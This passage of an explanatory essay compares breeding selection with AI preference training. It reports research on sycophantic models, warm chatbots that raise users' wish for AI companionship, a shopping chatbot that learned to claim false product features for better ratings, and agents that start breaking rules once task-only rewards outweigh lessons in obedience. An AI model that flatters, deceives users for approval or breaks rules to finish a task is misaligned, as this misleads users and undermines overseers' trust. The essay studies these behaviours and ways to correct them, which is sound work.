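Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

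After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions scored 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on that desire a month later. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

First impressions therefore overstated how much people would like a warm model later, and did not predict that they would want more of it. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with flattery, return visits could be a misleading measure of that satisfaction, since about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

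In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI model or a stranger for five minutes. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Most of this gap seems to come from the people who talked to a stranger. The share of them who preferred AI fell from about 62%, while the share in the AI group barely changed from about 68%. Stronger evidence of a shift towards AI comes from the same team's 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

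A change in preference isn't always a bad sign. Someone who expected an AI to be useless and found it helpful has learned something, and might stand by the new preference on reflection. Kirk and colleagues' results are more worrying because people wanted more of something they liked less and that did them no measurable good. In both studies, however, researchers decided how the models should behave, so the experiments show that a model can change what people want, but not that training on approval would teach it to do so.

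### What would show influence on real selectors

To test whether a model misleads evaluators, researchers need tasks that the model has enough information to solve and whose answers experts can verify. They could train one copy of the model on evaluators' choices and another on the same choices shuffled at random, then show new evaluators wrong answers from both. If the evaluators accept a larger share of the first copy's wrong answers, training on approval has made errors more convincing. Giving some evaluators more time and better tools would show how much the problem depends on hasty judging.

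Testing whether a model has changed what people want takes two rounds. In the first, researchers would randomly assign people to use one of the two copies for several weeks, then have everyone compare the same answers from an unrelated model. Any consistent difference between the groups' choices would show that their tastes had changed. In the second, the researchers would train new models on each group's choices. If the trait the first copy gained became stronger in the model trained on its users' choices, the change in taste would have affected selection.

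Even a weak feedback loop of this kind can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose the model's warmth starts at 0 and users' taste for warmth starts at 1. In each round, training adds 0.2 times the current taste to the model's warmth, and using the model adds 0.1 times its current warmth to users' taste. After 10 rounds, warmth reaches 2.5, compared with 2 if taste had stayed fixed. After 20 rounds, it reaches 9.9, compared with 4.

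These numbers are invented, and real people's tastes have limits. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people preferred moderately warm models to the warmest ones, so the process might stop early. Experimenters could test for it with a harmless trait, such as a fondness for metaphors, to avoid exposing anyone to harmful advice.

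## Can selectors remove the traits they did not want?

Breeders have dealt with unwanted traits for far longer than AI developers have, and their standard remedy is to score each animal on more than one trait. A selection index adds the measurements together:

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are an animal's measured traits, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, credit the method to a paper by Smith on plant selection. The breeder first decides how much one unit of each trait is worth. The best weights depend on those values, on how strongly each trait is inherited and on how the traits are correlated. Kempthorne and Nordskog developed a restricted index, which improves one trait while holding another constant.

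Flat-faced dogs make a convenient example. Suppose again that facial flatness and airway obstruction each have a heritability of 0.4 and a genetic correlation of 0.5, and that breeders keep the top tenth. Suppose also that the environment affects the two traits independently. The genetic covariance is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the change in obstruction is proportional to

0.2b₁ + 0.4b₂

where b₁ is the weight on flatness and b₂ the weight on obstruction. Obstruction stays level if b₂ is minus half of b₁. The table gives the average change per generation in standard deviations.

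| Breeder's score | Flatness | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness alone | +0.70 | +0.35 |
| Flatness − ½ × obstruction | +0.51 | 0 |
| Flatness − obstruction | +0.28 | −0.28 |

The last row shows the best index for a breeder who values one unit less obstruction as much as one unit more flatness. Keeping obstruction constant slows progress towards a flatter face by about a quarter.

Holding one trait constant can reduce the gains in others, by an amount that depends on the traits. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, calculated the reduction for hybrid wheat, in which yield and protein content have a genetic correlation of −0.40. With their faster breeding scheme, an ordinary index raised expected yield by 1.05 decitonnes (105 kg) per hectare a year and lowered protein by 0.06 percentage points. A restricted index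 held protein constant and raised expected yield by 0.95 decitonnes. In *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken*, holding some traits constant reduced the gains in others under two breeding goals but increased them under a third.

### Selecting whole cages of hens

An index requires breeders to measure the unwanted trait. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, and breeders can't easily record which hens are responsible. Selecting hens for their own egg production can make the pecking worse if the best layers do well at their cage-mates' expense.

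William Muir therefore selected hens by the performance of their group. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, he housed the daughters of each sire together in nine-bird cages, then kept or rejected the whole family. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, add that eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. This figure counts hens that die early, so part of the increase came from lower mortality.

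A later comparison included hens from the same commercial line after about 20 more years of selection for individual productivity in single-bird cages. In 12-bird cages, 89% of these hens died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of an unselected line and 20% of Muir's. The commercial hens laid more eggs than the other lines when housed alone, but did worse than Muir's in groups. The cages had full light and the hens had untrimmed beaks, so these death rates are higher than is normal on farms.

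Muir's hens were somewhat less productive in single cages, but they survived heat better than the other lines, a trait nobody had selected for. Selection by cage worked without anyone measuring pecking, because the group's result already reflected the harm it caused.

### New stock and breeding rules for dogs

Neither method can remove a harmful gene variant that every candidate carries. Purebred Dalmatians all had a mutation that leaves too much uric acid in the urine and can cause bladder stones. In 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer. Breeders then mated the descendants to Dalmatians for many generations, each time keeping dogs that had inherited the Pointer's normal variant. After ten such matings, a dog has on average 1/2,048 Pointer ancestry. Persuading the breed's enthusiasts was harder than the breeding, and the American Kennel Club didn't fully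 accept these dogs until 2011.

Flat faces are harder to remove because buyers want them, and many would buy the same breed again. The Netherlands restricts breeding from dogs with extremely short muzzles. Such a rule acts directly on the cause of the breathing disease, but it can fail if buyers import their puppies.

### Penalising agreement

AI developers can correct a reward much as breeders correct an index. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and m₀ the average over those that correct it. The penalty to subtract from each agreeing answer's reward is

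λ = τ ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example about muscle turning into fat, with τ = 1, m₁ is 2.47 and m₀ is 1.84. The penalty is therefore 0.29 points. Without it, training raised agreement from 50% to 57%. With it, agreement stays at 50%, and the careful correction's share rises to 45% instead of 38%. At τ = 0.25 no penalty is necessary, because training already reduces agreement.

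Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that satisfy the constraint, this one is closest to the normally trained model in KL divergence. Like a restricted index, the penalty only keeps the trait at its existing level. A model that agreed with half of its users' false beliefs before training would still do so afterwards, which matters because much sycophancy seems to be present before preference training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Under strong optimisation, a model could learn to endorse the belief in ways the detector misses, for example by presenting facts selectively. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training.

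In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar correction. They trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the highest-scoring comment for each poem. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem under the original reward, but less under the corrected one. They left it to future work to check whether the correction harmed other qualities. Picking from 32 answers also gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the classifier's mistakes than reinforcement learning would.

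Developers can treat length the same way. In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues published ODIN, a method in which a reward model scores length and content separately and training uses only the content score. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But if users like long answers because they are more complete, a crude penalty on length will also make answers less complete.

### Stubbornness in place of sycophancy

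A model that has learned to resist users may also resist good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* by challenging models' correct answers without giving a reason, and by offering a reference note when an answer was wrong. They then used preference training to make small models resist pressure, with or without also training them to accept evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

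| Test | Resistance only: yields to pressure | Resistance only: accepts evidence | Both: yields to pressure | Both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only for resistance worked well on obscure facts but made it far less willing to accept evidence when checking facts. Training it both to resist and to accept evidence worked better, but across four models and four tests, this failed to improve the two abilities together in seven of 16 cases.

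The same pattern appears in newer commercial models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed their answer when a user or an apparently reliable source suggested another. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 was missing useful corrections as well as avoiding errors. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

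Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models give in to users mainly because they give too much weight to any claim in the conversation. In one test, they told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, but the models followed the user's mistake about as often. Training on approval could still have taught models to trust users too much, but telling them that the user won't see the answer does little to correct this.

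Some evidence suggests that models can learn to resist pressure without becoming stubborn. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell to near zero when models were asked to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to genuine evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained with its method, SMART, resisted wrong suggestions but still accepted 65% to 80% of users' correct ones. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that several other methods reduce a model's general ability.

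### Better-informed judges and later feedback

Developers can also change who judges an answer or what the judge knows. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people rate answers too generously when the answers share their own mistakes. If so, someone other than the user should do the rating, but nobody has yet tested this by having users and other people rate the same answers. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people found more of the flaws in a summary when they could consult criticisms written by an AI model, though the study did not show that this leads to a better model.

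The strongest result comes from changing when people judge. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. When trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to raise false hopes, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. The researchers also trained a chatbot on ratings collected only after they had simulated what happened following the purchase. Its description of the television didn't affect the simulated outcome, so exaggerating no longer improved its rating.

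Language models simulated the shoppers during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
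| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. Like Muir's cage selection, later feedback penalised the harm without anyone having to identify the behaviour that caused it. The chatbot trained on later feedback also invented fewer facts on separate tests. Its sycophancy hardly changed, at 66.7% compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate ratings.

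The method suits advice whose results are quick and easy to check. A shopper soon discovers whether a television has the right resolution, but someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice may never know how staying would have turned out.

### Written principles

Developers also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI does this in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases that specific instructions don't cover.

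A principle changes behaviour only if training or instructions put it into effect. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy before the flattering update of April 2025. Principles can also have side effects. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, rewarding supportiveness made models slightly more sycophantic, and a principle of care could do the same if graders mistake comfort for care. Developers could check for this by training two copies of a model, one with the principle and one without, and testing both for flattery and stubbornness.

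### Will selectors use the remedies?

Poultry farmers also limited pecking by trimming the hens' beaks and dimming the lights. This reduced the damage and let breeders keep selecting for individual productivity. AI companies may also prefer a cheap fix that leaves the approval signal unchanged, especially if customers like the trait.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend and others that the new model was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer too, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

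The protests show that users can make a company reverse a decision, but not that those users wanted flattery. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or writing style, or disliked losing a familiar tool overnight. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, because people with free accounts couldn't choose it. OpenAI still withdrew the model, so protest from a devoted minority didn't keep it available permanently.

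People are more willing to return to a flattering model, so a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to tolerate flattery. But a shop that has to refund unhappy customers has a reason to prefer Liang and colleagues' second chatbot, which barely reduced immediate satisfaction. Companies are therefore more likely to adopt a remedy when they bear some of the cost of bad advice.

AI companies have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. But rates varied widely among the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested in 2026, even between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which come from the same company. These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but they show that very low rates are possible and that many current models don't achieve them.

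### How long does a correction last?

Developers often follow preference training with training that rewards only completed tasks, which could undo what people taught the model. Brennan, Lo and Zhao study this with an evolutionary model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). Many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only copies that took it reproduce. If it rewards the task 80% of the time, a population whose copies all always choose the task dies out the first time obedience is rewarded. A population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies choose the task and 20% obey.

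An agent can learn these proportions by counting past rewards. Suppose it has met a situation h times among people who always rewarded obedience, and then meets it n times in training that rewards only the task. If it started with no leaning either way, the probability that it breaks the rule is

(n + 1)/(h + n + 2)

This is about 1% after 100 lessons in obedience. Twelve task-only exposures raise it to 11%, and 100 such exposures raise it to 50%. The table assumes that someone checks one randomly chosen copy at each exposure.

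| Lessons in obedience | Task-only exposures before half the copies break the rule | Exposures before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Giving an agent a hundred times as many lessons delays the reversal a hundredfold but the first violation only about ninefold, because the delay before the first violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of lessons. The first violation comes even sooner in large deployments. With 1,000 lessons and 100 copies under observation, it becomes likely after only four exposures. An agent that forgets is far more vulnerable. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only exposures are enough to reverse any amount of earlier teaching.

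Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks on 144 situations, with about 139 lessons in each. Some networks kept training on stored examples from their whole history, a technique called replay, while others trained only on the newest example. Among networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, those without replay broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four task-only exposures per situation. Those with replay broke it 12% of the time after 21 exposures. Networks that learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions kept following the rule if they had replay. But even before any task-only training, they broke it 69% of the time when a task was worth twice as much as any they had seen.

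Brennan and colleagues say these results may not carry over to language models, and they propose an experiment to find out. Their agent can always tell which situation it is in and can't ask for clarification or manipulate its evaluators. The best proportions also change if copies that choose wrongly still leave some descendants, or if different copies face different rewards. But OLMo 3 echoed opinions more after training on checkable answers, which is consistent with their warning.

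Replay would help developers keep a correction, but it can also preserve the trait they want to remove. When the networks were first trained only on the task, with about 14 exposures per situation, those with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 139 obedience lessons. A network without replay was breaking it less often than that within about 30 lessons spread over all the situations. Developers who mix old preference data into later training would therefore need to remove the examples that taught the unwanted trait. Those examples can be hard to identify, as they were for OLMo 3's sycophancy.
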